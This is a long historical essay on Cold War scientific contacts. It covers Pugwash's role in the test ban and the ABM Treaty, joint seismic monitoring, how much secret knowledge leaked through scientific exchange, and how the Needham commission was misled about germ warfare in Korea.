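The argument then narrowed to the number of annual inspections. The Americans came down from about twenty to seven, and the Soviets offered two or three. Khrushchev believed Dean had hinted at two to four, but Dean insisted he had never gone below eight. A 1963 Western message to Khrushchev, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, called the difference over automatic stations "fairly narrow" and said the gap between three inspections and seven should not be impossible to close.

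The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) attribute this omission to fears on both sides. American opponents of a ban claimed, with some exaggeration, that the Soviets could weaken a test's seismic signal 300-fold by conducting it in a huge cavern. The Soviets were "paranoid" about inspectors. Senator Dodd, whose staff had attacked Pugwash in 1961, now argued that the United States should reject any treaty that might let even small tests go undetected.

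The best-known Pugwash contribution to the test ban, the proposal for unmanned seismic stations known as black boxes, concerned underground tests, which the treaty didn't ban. Kennedy had told Khrushchev in the autumn of 1962 that they already agreed in their approach to tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and the final treaty required no seismic stations. It could probably have come about without the black box proposal.

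A more generous reading is that the boxes kept the negotiations moving. Moscow had rejected inspections outright in November 1961, and a year later Khrushchev accepted a few of them. But in his letter of December 1962, he gave a different reason for optimism: with the Cuban missile crisis over, the two leaders could solve the "far simpler question" of testing. The crisis in October may have done more to soften his position than the proposal for the boxes in September.

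Public fear of fallout also pushed governments towards a ban. A 2001 study by American health agencies, cited by the National Security Archive, tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Ending atmospheric tests was therefore worthwhile whoever deserves the credit, though the United States and the Soviet Union could still develop weapons through underground tests.

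Six weeks after the signing, Pugwash met at Dubrovnik. The proceedings, Pugwash (1963), include a greeting from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who wrote that scientists' ideas could help politicians "as they have done before". In his greeting, Kennedy praised the treaty but did not credit Pugwash for it. One working group looked for ways to extend the ban to underground tests, and recommended that the nuclear powers exchange seismic records and that specialists from different nations run a station together.

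### Why a missile shield can be dangerous

American scientists came to think that anti-ballistic missiles would make war more likely, although they are meant only to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Rani explains the reasoning in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. If one country builds a good missile defense, its rival can no longer be sure of being able to retaliate. The rival's cheapest remedy is to build more warheads than the defense can stop, which speeds up the arms race.

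A missile shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. A shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a surprise strike on their launch sites. If both countries have shields, the one that strikes first has an advantage, and each knows that the other sees this too.

All this assumes that peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate. In the early 1960s the Soviet military was still focused on striking first if an American attack seemed imminent, and Soviet Pugwash participants did not at first accept the American logic of deterrence. In a 1992 article on "epistemic communities" (networks of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works), Emanuel Adler argued that the idea of nuclear arms control developed among American strategists and scientists and then spread to Moscow. Two Pugwash regulars, Doty and Wiesner, belonged to a Harvard-MIT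 seminar around 1960, along with Kissinger, Bundy and the economist Thomas Schelling.

The Americans brought the argument to Pugwash early. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, submitted a paper on missile defence and international relations to the Dubrovnik conference. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was still deeply sceptical. By the end of that year he was more sympathetic, which two Americans who knew him before and after attributed to informal meetings in between. The physicist Frank von Hippel gives a similar account of the 1964 conversations in *Arms Control Physics*, adding that the Americans also argued that defences would not work against a determined adversary. In his Physics Today article, he writes that the Soviets were persuaded and that this contributed to the ABM Treaty.

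The conferences seem to have mattered here mostly because they led to smaller meetings. The Soviet-American study group, which was Szilard's idea, gave the scientists time to argue properly. Using sources that nobody had systematically evaluated, the political scientist Bernd Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers and the conferences as an important communications forum, but he also finds clear limits to what they could do. His earlier report, *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996), is about the study group and the ABM Treaty.

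It is less clear how the argument got from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders. The scientists had personal and institutional ties to Brezhnev, the prime minister and the commission that handled arms control. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it, and their disagreement attracted the leadership's attention. Soviet officials sat in on the study group that December. Evangelista even suggests that a KGB agent in the Soviet delegation could have reported the discussions directly to Soviet leaders, in which case the surveillance that Western participants had reason to resent would also have helped their best argument reach those leaders.

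None of this proves that the leaders listened, and very little direct evidence survives of the advice they received. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than one might have hoped, according to interview notes that Russian Peace and Democracy published as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Soviet officials did start to use the language of strategic stability, but perhaps only because the Americans liked to hear it.

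The treaty also has other good explanations. Brezhnev wanted an arms control success. American officials would have made the case against missile defence to the Soviets in the official talks even if no scientist had. And Soviet leaders may have concluded that their own interceptors didn't work, so they were giving up very little. Rani considers it about equally likely that Soviet experts had lost faith in the technology and the leaders would have signed anyway, or that enough optimism remained for the scientists' argument to be crucial.

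Rani still calls the case a "big win" for track II diplomacy. That seems too strong for a conclusion that rests on roughly even odds, and a reader of the study made a similar objection. There is good evidence that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only suggestive evidence that this changed Soviet policy.

Even the treaty's effect on nuclear danger is open to doubt. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had near-term plans for the kind of nationwide shield the treaty prohibited. Rani thinks the treaty's main value was that it improved relations and made later agreements easier. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time, so the scientists' theory was at most part of the reason Washington signed.

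### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan refused. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and close adviser to Gorbachev, wanted an unofficial laboratory that could detect nuclear explosions. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy set up seismic stations around each other's main test sites. Velikhov consulted his colleagues, obtained government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement.

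The American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July. They and their Soviet colleagues began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They first measured background noise on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the site. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep to reduce surface noise, and chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used.

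A small explosion may stand out at high seismic frequencies even when an earthquake hides it at low ones. Von Hippel and his co-authors illustrate this with recordings that a Norwegian station made on 14 September 1979. A distant earthquake dominates the record between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz there is a sharp spike from a half-kiloton Soviet test.

The team also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. Without that calibration, a seismologist can mistake a small explosion in rock that transmits waves well for a larger one in rock that transmits them poorly. The project couldn't prove that every secret test would be detected, but it produced measurements from next to a Soviet test site and disproved the common assumption that Moscow would never let Americans make them.

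In 1988 the American and Soviet governments carried out their own Joint Verification Experiment to test ways of checking the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which neither country had ratified. American scientists measured the yield of a Soviet nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The Americans favoured estimating yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried close to the bomb, while the Soviets preferred seismometers. The experiment showed that each side could work at the other's test site and estimate the yield of a large explosion. It provided little evidence about whether either side could detect small, hidden ones, because everybody knew in advance where and when the bombs would go off. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

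The NRDC project had a more visible effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets also held back. Von Hippel and colleagues say that the Soviet display of openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. The Senate took another six years to agree. In October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, President George H. W. Bush signed a testing moratorium into law. The law required negotiations on a complete test ban, which produced a treaty in 1996. The treaty still hasn't entered into force, though every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

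The three physicists took part in these events and want younger colleagues to follow their example, so they are not neutral judges. But many of the facts they report are easy to check, and the causal chain is shorter than in the earlier cases. The stations would not have existed if the scientists had stayed at home, though it remains uncertain how many votes the stations changed.

Later visits followed the same pattern. In 1987 Velikhov arranged for American members of Congress to see a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the United States said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing a missile defence. This finding was reassuring about the radar's purpose, but the treaty also restricted where such radars could be built, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested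 radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a nuclear warhead 70 metres away. The result was directly relevant to a current dispute, because American negotiators had maintained that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive checks.

### The case against giving Pugwash credit

Many observers think activists and scientists had negligible influence on the end of the Cold War, according to the publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. Leaders had stronger reasons to act, and Evangelista's own list of them includes rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and the Soviet memory of the Second World War. He makes a much more modest claim than Millionshchikov, concluding that transnational contacts were crucial to Soviet policy "at times", mainly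 because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society.

Pugwash was also quick to claim credit. A newsletter, Pugwash (1964), said there was "little doubt" that Pugwash discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to keep a minimum deterrent during disarmament. It named two notable contributions to those discussions, but one dated from 1963, too late to have inspired the proposal.

Rubinson's 2019 literature review is more favourable to Pugwash. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises it for the foundation that paid for it and finds a "fairly strong case" that the conferences influenced politics. The review quotes people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties who credited Pugwash. It also reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This testimony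 is useful, but a statesman's compliments to a peace campaigner are weak evidence, and officials such as Wiesner had themselves taken part in Pugwash. Karnofsky adds that a literature review falls short of a detailed case study. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write of the organisation's "modest impact on world politics".

Rubinson has also argued, more critically, that Pugwash scientists helped to keep deterrence in place and a full test ban out of reach. This is compatible with his review, since an organisation can have influence and use it for limited ends. American and Soviet delegates in the 1960s treated deterrence as the starting point for discussion, while their Japanese colleagues wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. A working group at Dubrovnik agreed that the superpowers alone should keep an "umbrella" of nuclear forces while everyone disarmed.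 Opposing missile defence went further towards accepting deterrence, since it meant that both countries would leave their own cities exposed.

The charge about the test ban is weaker. The scientists treated a complete ban as a problem of detection, which did invite opponents like Dodd to demand a certainty that no instrument could provide. But Dodd would surely have demanded it anyway, and Pugwash kept looking for ways to extend the treaty to underground tests.

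### Who persuaded whom

In these cases, Moscow got publicity and quotable statements from Pugwash, but these won it very few concessions from Western governments. Three Americans signed the black-box statement, but Kennedy kept asking for inspections until the talks on underground tests failed.

Soviet positions moved further. In 1959 Topchiev denounced Szilard's case for mutual deterrence, but in 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty that left both countries' cities largely undefended. The Presidium also told delegates in 1959 to rebut Western complaints about weak controls on testing, but in 1986 the Academy invited American seismologists to Semipalatinsk. Western scientists had argued for both changes for years. They clearly persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues about missile defence, and probably helped those colleagues persuade Soviet leaders. The opening of Semipalatinsk owed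 at least as much to Gorbachev, who had decided to stop testing before Cochran made his proposal.

In 1986 the Soviets also influenced Americans, as Velikhov's openness served Soviet policy and helped turn the House of Representatives against Reagan's policy. A critic could fairly call that an attempt to sway a rival's legislature. But the American seismologists had chosen their own instruments and could read the results themselves, so they did not have to trust a Soviet colleague who might be following a directive.

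## How much secret knowledge passed through Cold War scientific exchange?

Lüscher quotes no KGB reports from Pugwash, but a full record survives of an earlier Soviet attempt to learn nuclear secrets by talking to a scientist. In November 1945 three Soviet visitors questioned Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the American atomic bomb project. Their superiors sent Stalin the questions, the answers and an expert's assessment.

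### Twenty-two questions for Niels Bohr

Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who also ran the Soviet atomic project, ordered the mission. He sent Colonel Vasilevsky, the deputy head of a new atomic intelligence department, with a physicist named Yakov Terletsky and an interpreter. Officially they were looking for scientific equipment the Germans had looted. Terletsky carried a letter of introduction from Kapitsa, an old friend of Bohr's. Kapitsa wrote it at Beria's insistence but, contrary to his usual practice, did not call Terletsky a friend.

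*Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet “Witnesses”*, by the historian Zubok, and a companion article by the physicist Yuri Smirnov discuss the documents, which surfaced in 1994. According to Smirnov, a Danish intermediary asked Bohr to meet the visitor confidentially, but Bohr agreed only to an open conversation. Bohr's son Aage recalled that his father warned Danish, British and American intelligence and had him sit in on both meetings.

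Kurchatov and his colleagues on the Soviet atomic project had prepared 22 questions for Bohr. They wanted to know how the Americans separated uranium 235, the isotope used in bombs, what they used to cool their reactors, and how often they removed the plutonium. Bohr said the Americans used two well-known separation methods, gaseous diffusion and mass spectrography, on an enormous scale. He said their reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons and ordinary water for cooling. He had never visited a plant, he said, and knew only from hearsay that the plutonium came out about once a week. When Terletsky asked exactly how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, Bohr would say only that it was more than two.

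Almost everything Bohr told Terletsky was already public. On 12 August 1945 the US government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, and a Russian translation was ready for the press before the two men met. Smirnov compared Bohr's answers with the report and found hardly anything new in them. Bohr was slightly more precise about the number of neutrons released per fission, which the report put between one and three. The exact American figure, 2.5, stayed secret until 1950, but physicists had published a figure of 2.3 before the war.

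One of Bohr's answers might even have misled the Soviets. Terletsky's last question was whether the bomb used compression, and Bohr reportedly replied that there was no need for it. But the bomb dropped on Nagasaki worked by compressing a ball of plutonium with explosives. Kurchatov did not have to rely on Bohr for this, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union. In a bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), the historian David Holloway describes a detailed report on the plutonium bomb, drawn from Fuchs's information, that Kurchatov and his chief weapon designer used as the basis for the first Soviet bomb. The conversation with Bohr gave Soviet intelligence little more than the contents of a published book.

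An expert who only repeats what is in print can still help a rival by confirming that it is true. Kurchatov assessed Bohr's answers in half a page. He picked out one theoretical remark for further analysis and noted that the answer about separating uranium had "completely satisfied" Isaak Kikoin, the physicist who had asked. Smirnov treats this as politeness towards Beria, which it may have been. But Kikoin was in charge of gaseous diffusion for the Soviet project, and he may have been glad to hear from Bohr that the Americans really did use it. Not all Soviet intelligence officers trusted the Smyth Report. Alexander Feklisov, who handled Fuchs in London, claimed in his memoirs that it contained disinformation aimed at Soviet scientists.

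Pavel Sudoplatov, who had headed the intelligence department behind the mission, claimed in his 1994 memoir, *Special Tasks*, that the first Soviet reactor would not start, so Terletsky showed Bohr a drawing and Bohr pointed to "the trouble spot". The documents refute this. Kurchatov's team only began preparing the reactor's building in early 1946, after the meetings, and the reactor started without difficulty that December. Beria's report to Stalin does not mention a faulty reactor, and Beria would hardly have left out such a success. Sudoplatov was in his eighties and relying on his memory of a department he had led for only a year.

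Soviet secrecy also hampered the mission. Terletsky knew very little about the Soviet project, which made it safe to send him abroad but left him poorly equipped to ask follow-up questions. Afterwards he and the interpreter spent a day reconstructing the answers from memory, although the interpreter did not understand the physics and Terletsky did not understand all of the English. Somebody like Kurchatov might have learned more from Bohr, but sending him would have put the Soviet project's own secrets at risk.

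Bohr also gave Terletsky a message for Moscow, that international control was the only defence against the bomb, and Beria included it in his report to Stalin. Smirnov calls this the mission's only genuine success, though there is no sign that Stalin acted on it. Bohr was unusually well prepared, so his case is a poor guide to what a less careful scientist might give away.

### What American intelligence could count

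In the early 1980s American officials became alarmed about how much Western technology was reaching the Soviet military, and the Reagan administration considered restricting what scientists could tell foreigners. An April 1982 CIA paper, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), described several thousand Soviet bloc officers collecting technology full time. It attributed the "overwhelming majority" of militarily significant acquisitions to the intelligence services.

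One of the CIA's examples was William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence firm. A Polish intelligence officer, working under cover as a company executive, befriended him as a neighbour who shared his interest in sport. Bell was short of money, and over three years he sold the Poles more than 20 classified reports for $110,000. Conversation helped the officer recruit Bell, but Bell delivered the secrets on microfilm.

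The CIA was also worried about academic visitors. In each of the previous two years, it had judged more than a third of about 50 proposals under one exchange programme for graduate students and young faculty completely unacceptable. It described a Soviet visitor who got himself assigned to research on fuel-air explosives. The agency inferred that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons, but it did not name a weapon that resulted.

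In May 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, estimated before the Senate that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology acquired from the West (*Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, 1982). Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications. He said that "only a small percentage" came from direct exchanges between scientists and students.

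The most thorough attempt to find out how much secret knowledge leaked through scientific exchange was the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson. The panel received secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and six members with higher clearances saw further evidence. The panel concluded that scientific communication was "a very small part" of the leakage, and none of the well-documented losses had involved open scientific communication.

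The panel acknowledged that the evidence was weak. To measure the loss through any one channel, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon, and repeat this for many other cases, which nobody had done. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) added in their *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that the intelligence agencies had concentrated on bigger channels and had not looked specifically for losses through open communication, so finding one was a "needle in the haystack" problem. The panel also depended on the same agencies as Inman, so its agreement with him isn't independent confirmation.

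The agencies had evidence that some visitors had abused their status by studying subjects outside their agreed field or trying to evade travel limits. In one or two cases, a visitor had clearly broken the law. But Deutch and colleagues found that the agencies sometimes counted excessive time in the library as suspicious, and remarked that most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses by such criteria.

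The government's screening committee formally reviewed only about 7 per cent of the exchange programmes it saw. It judged about a third of those reviewed, or roughly 2 per cent of all the programmes it saw, to pose significant problems. The CIA's figure of more than a third isn't directly comparable, because it describes one programme for young researchers. Officials also refused or changed some of the riskiest visits, which helped to keep losses low, so the low losses don't show that the exchanges would have been harmless without controls.

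For dialogues like Pugwash, the panel's most useful distinction was between information and know-how. Scientists can pass on information, such as a theory or news of who is working on what, in a paper or a conversation. Know-how is the practical skill of getting an experiment or a production process to work. A visitor typically acquires it by joining in the work for months, as scientists from rival states later did in biological laboratories. American intelligence agencies worried most about know-how, which a few days of discussion can hardly convey. The panel's six members with higher clearances found that information flowed more evenly between senior scientists than between junior ones, and that American participants had supplied significant intelligence about Soviet military technology.

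### Better numbers in 1985

In September 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense issued an unsigned update, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. In a covering note to one recipient, Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, said the reader might find its "graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). This suggests that the CIA wrote the update.

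The 1985 paper was much better informed than the earlier studies because it drew on Soviet data about the Military-Industrial Commission. The commission collected requests for Western technology from twelve industries, assigned them to agencies, and reported each year on the results. Between 1976 and 1980 the agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests. Soviet and allied intelligence services met about 60 to 70 per cent of these and were involved in about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Moscow considered most significant. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which worked largely through academic and business contacts, met about 20 per cent of requests but supplied only about 5 per cent of the most significant material.

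The paper classified acquisitions by the agency that collected them, not by the method used, so that last figure is not the share that came from scientific exchange. KGB officers sometimes travelled as members of scientific exchanges, and anything they overheard would count as the KGB's. Much of what the Academy collected, on the other hand, may have come from journals. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents the programme gathered each year were unclassified.

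The paper's evidence on conferences gives a better idea of scale. The Soviets had identified at least 35 scientific conferences as potential sources, on subjects such as radar, lasers and missiles. By their own estimate, material from the seven that the paper ranked highest saved about 100 man-years of work. Documents on the radar of one American fighter, the F-18, probably saved more than a thousand man-years. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings, but they had reason to exaggerate both figures. At these conferences, engineers presented applied research, which should have been far more useful to weapon designers than a discussion of disarmament.

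The 1985 figures therefore support the Corson panel's main conclusion that scientific meetings were a minor source compared with stolen documents and illegally exported equipment. But Soviet agencies targeted the meetings deliberately and sometimes found them useful, and the number of American academic centres on Soviet collection lists had grown from about 20 to more than 60.

### Classify it or leave it open

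The National Academies' Corson panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions. It had to be developing rapidly, have a direct military use or involve production techniques, offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit soon, and be unavailable from other countries with looser controls. If a technology met all four conditions but did not merit classification, the panel accepted limited restrictions written into research contracts. For example, a contract could bar citizens of certain countries from a project, or give the government 60 days to comment on a manuscript but no power to forbid publication.

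The Reagan administration chose a simpler rule in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. The directive left federally funded "fundamental research" unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". This meant basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not industrial development, design or production. Agencies could control fundamental research for national security only by classifying it, and they had to consider classification before awarding a grant.

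The directive, dated the same month as the alarming Pentagon paper, cited the Corson report's finding that universities were a minor source of leakage. The directive's rule was less flexible than the panel's but much easier to follow, because a scientist preparing for a conference abroad could find out whether the government had classified a result but could hardly be expected to judge how soon the Soviet Union might benefit from it.

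The directive made an exception for restrictions in existing laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon warned of a loophole. Export law falls under the exception, and its rules on deemed exports can cover what an American tells a foreign colleague in the United States. The directive also did not cover private research. This gap mattered less in 1985, when the government paid for most basic research at American universities.

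### What the West learned

Some very useful knowledge also passed from the Soviet Union to the West. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book with a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. The US Air Force had it translated, and in the 1970s a Lockheed engineer, Denys Overholser, used the method in a program that predicted how visible an aircraft would be to radar. The program helped Lockheed design the F-117 stealth aircraft. Overholser did not need to meet Ufimtsev to learn the method, so a ban on conversations between them would not have protected it.

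Soviet physicists also developed the tokamak, a ring-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot gas needed for nuclear fusion. In 1968 they announced much better results than Western laboratories had achieved, but many Western physicists doubted them. The next year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures the Soviets had reported. This gave Western physicists the confidence to change direction. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and other laboratories followed.

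In 1976, Leonid Rudakov of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow visited American laboratories and gave talks that included an idea the United States classified. He worked on electron-beam fusion, and his group reported producing fusion neutrons that year, according to Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron‐beam fusion* (1977). Rudakov explained that a beam's energy could first turn into X-rays, which would then compress the fuel. The idea was classified because hydrogen bombs use X-rays in a similar way. American officials reportedly told his listeners not to repeat what he had said.

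American weapon designers already understood the principle. They learned from Rudakov that Soviet scientists understood it too and could discuss it abroad. The United States still kept significant parts of its own work on this kind of fusion secret for many more years. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) dates the decision to declassify some of that work to December 1993.

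Unlike the Bohr case, the Rudakov case shows that a scientist can convey a sensitive idea in a few minutes if the idea is simple and the listeners are expert enough to see its importance. The years of engineering needed to make it work are harder to convey, but a rival with good engineers may only need to know which approach is worth trying.

### Telling Moscow about locks

A government sometimes wants its rival to learn something. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, and American officials worried that somebody might seize or fire one without authority. Engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962.

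The administration decided it would be safer if the Soviet Union used such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described them in a public speech that the administration meant Moscow to hear. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so helping the Soviet Union prevent one also protected the United States.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) explains why this was possible. The early locks were a fairly simple addition to a weapon. An American could describe the principle, a coded switch that interrupts the arming circuit, without revealing anything about how the explosive and nuclear parts worked. Soviet engineers, who knew their own weapons, could then design a version to fit them.

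More advanced safety devices are harder to share because engineers build them deep into the weapon. Explaining one properly may require discussing the weapon's design and sharing the practical knowledge that the Corson panel called know-how. Ding argues that scientists can still share such technology if they have worked together long enough to trust each other and to know which subjects to avoid. He points out that the United States cooperated with Russia on complex safety technology after the Cold War but refused to share similar technology with China in the 1990s.

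The simplest security rule would be to keep contacts short and general. That reduces the risk of leaks, but his argument suggests it may also limit scientists to sharing the simplest safety measures. But four cases cannot prove that trust made the difference. Russia after 1991 was also weaker and friendlier than China, and the United States urgently wanted to secure Russia's weapons.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

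American and Chinese scientists resumed contact after the political opening of the early 1970s. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives a first-hand account of the nuclear side of this contact in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He describes China as a latecomer eager to learn, and the United States as the leader in the field, eager to resume work that the revolution of 1949 had interrupted. Because of this imbalance, China was bound to gain more technical knowledge than the United States, as the Soviet Union had in its exchanges.

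In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories began a formal programme with their Chinese counterparts on verifying arms control agreements and on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. In Beijing in July 1998, the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting such material. The programme appealed to American officials for much the same reason as the locks, since stolen Chinese plutonium could threaten anyone.

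Less than a year later the programme was in trouble. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced in the arsenal. The report also warned that Chinese scientists used visits and conferences to draw secrets out of American colleagues a little at a time.

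That warning had some basis. In January 1985 Peter Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, travelled to Beijing, where he answered Chinese scientists' questions in a hotel room about laser fusion experiments that the United States still classified. Rudakov had discussed a closely related subject openly in 1976. Lee pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing on national defence information. The government had declassified much of the subject by then, and he received a year in a halfway house rather than prison. His case is stronger evidence of leakage through conversation than anything the Corson panel found, although it isn't clear how much his answers helped China.

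The W-88 case is much weaker evidence against the exchanges. The Chinese document that alarmed American investigators dated from 1988, several years before the formal laboratory programme began, so the programme could not have been its source. Investigators suspected another Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, but prosecutors never charged him with giving the design to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data.

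In an April 1999 damage assessment, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably accelerated its work on nuclear weapons. But they also listed contacts with scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks and China's own research among China's sources, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed. The Corson panel had the same problem in 1982.

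In December 1999 four specialists published a critique of the Cox report through Stanford University. One of them was the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who had examined the secret evidence for the Corson panel. The critique identified factual errors and inflammatory language, and argued that the committee had not supported some of its main conclusions. Cox's staff disputed this. The critics were right that the committee too often treated an opportunity to steal as evidence of theft, but they could not rule out undetected losses. Several of them had also spent years promoting scientific contact with China.

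The scandal ended the laboratory exchange programme in 1999, when China already had the W-88 information that had caused the greatest alarm. The two countries' weapon scientists lost their regular channel for working together on protecting nuclear material.

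## How were Western scientists misled about biological weapons?

Governments have also used contacts between scientists to spread false information. Two of the best-documented cases concern biological weapons. In 1952 an international commission, whose best-known member was the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham, endorsed a false charge that the United States was waging germ warfare in Korea. In the 1980s Soviet physicians told American specialists that tainted meat had caused an anthrax outbreak, when the real cause was a leak from a military laboratory.

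### The Needham commission

In February 1952 North Korea and China accused American aircraft of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. In March Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, claimed that 448 planes had done so over north-eastern China in six days. The United States denied it and called for a Red Cross investigation. But according to the report of the International Scientific Commission (1952), North Korea and China considered the Red Cross, and later the World Health Organization, too political to be impartial. They instead invited a group of scientists through the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation.

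The commission had six members, from Sweden, France, Britain, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union. The Soviet member, Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, was the only bacteriologist among them (Leitenberg, 2016, *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*). He had been the chief medical expert at a Soviet trial of Japanese officers who had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

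Buchanan (2001), in *The Courage of Galileo*, used Needham's private papers to show that he joined the commission reluctantly. The organisers had formally invited seven British scientists and sounded out ten more. When the experts stayed away, Needham agreed to go as a liaison officer because he spoke Chinese. He assured the president of the Royal Society that he could not be a member because the subject lay outside his competence, but eleven weeks later he signed the report as a full member.

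Needham had some good reasons to take the charge seriously. While running a British scientific mission in China during the war, he had come to believe that Japanese forces were spreading plague there. He also suspected, correctly, that the Americans had acquired Japanese expertise. The US government had given the head of the Japanese programme, Shiro Ishii, and his subordinates immunity in exchange for their data. But Needham was also inclined to believe the worst of American policy, and in April a newspaper quoted him as saying that the use of germ warfare seemed "apparent from all the evidence we have".

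### What the commission could check

The commission met 39 times that summer, according to the Needham Research Institute, and travelled through north-eastern China to Pyongyang. Its members conceded in their report that perfect proof might require a captured plane with its cargo intact and a crew ready to confess. They therefore looked for incidents in which several weaker signs coincided. For example, villagers might have seen a plane and then found a container or a swarm of insects, after which a laboratory detected dangerous bacteria and people fell ill. The timing of the swarms impressed the members most. Chinese experts had identified eighteen species of insects and spiders, and twelve of them had appeared six to fourteen weeks early.

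This method works if the signs come from independent sources, but here nearly all of them came through the Chinese and North Korean authorities. The members toured laboratories and questioned hundreds of witnesses, but their hosts did not let them visit the site of any new attack, and they could not confirm where specimens had come from. At a press conference, a reporter asked Needham what proof he had that the plague sample he had seen really came from a swarm of voles. "None," he answered, according to Leitenberg's article in *Deceiving the Deceivers*. Needham acknowledged that it might all be a patriotic conspiracy, but said he preferred "to believe the Chinese were not acting parts".

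The International Scientific Commission also had an explanation for each piece of missing evidence. In some places infected insects had appeared but nobody had fallen ill, mostly, the commission said, because villagers had destroyed the insects quickly. It gave the same reason for why no samples survived for testing in many cases. It published no total for the dead because, it argued, the figure would help the Americans assess their weapons. Any of these explanations could have been true, but together they left very little that could have counted against the charge.

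Four captured American airmen told the commission that they had dropped germ bombs. The members unanimously concluded that nobody had pressured the airmen. Needham later explained that he had not asked to speak to them alone because he did not want to hurt their captors' feelings. The airmen who had confessed retracted their statements once they were home, but they did so under threat of court martial, so the retractions are not very strong evidence either.

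On 31 August the six scientists signed a report concluding that American forces had used biological weapons. Needham told reporters in Britain that he was "95–97 per cent" sure. Buchanan found that Needham's confidence rested above all on his trust in Chinese colleagues, some of whom he had known for years. Needham did not believe that honest scientists had become dishonest when Mao's government took power, but he seems to have given much less thought to whether they might be afraid to contradict it.

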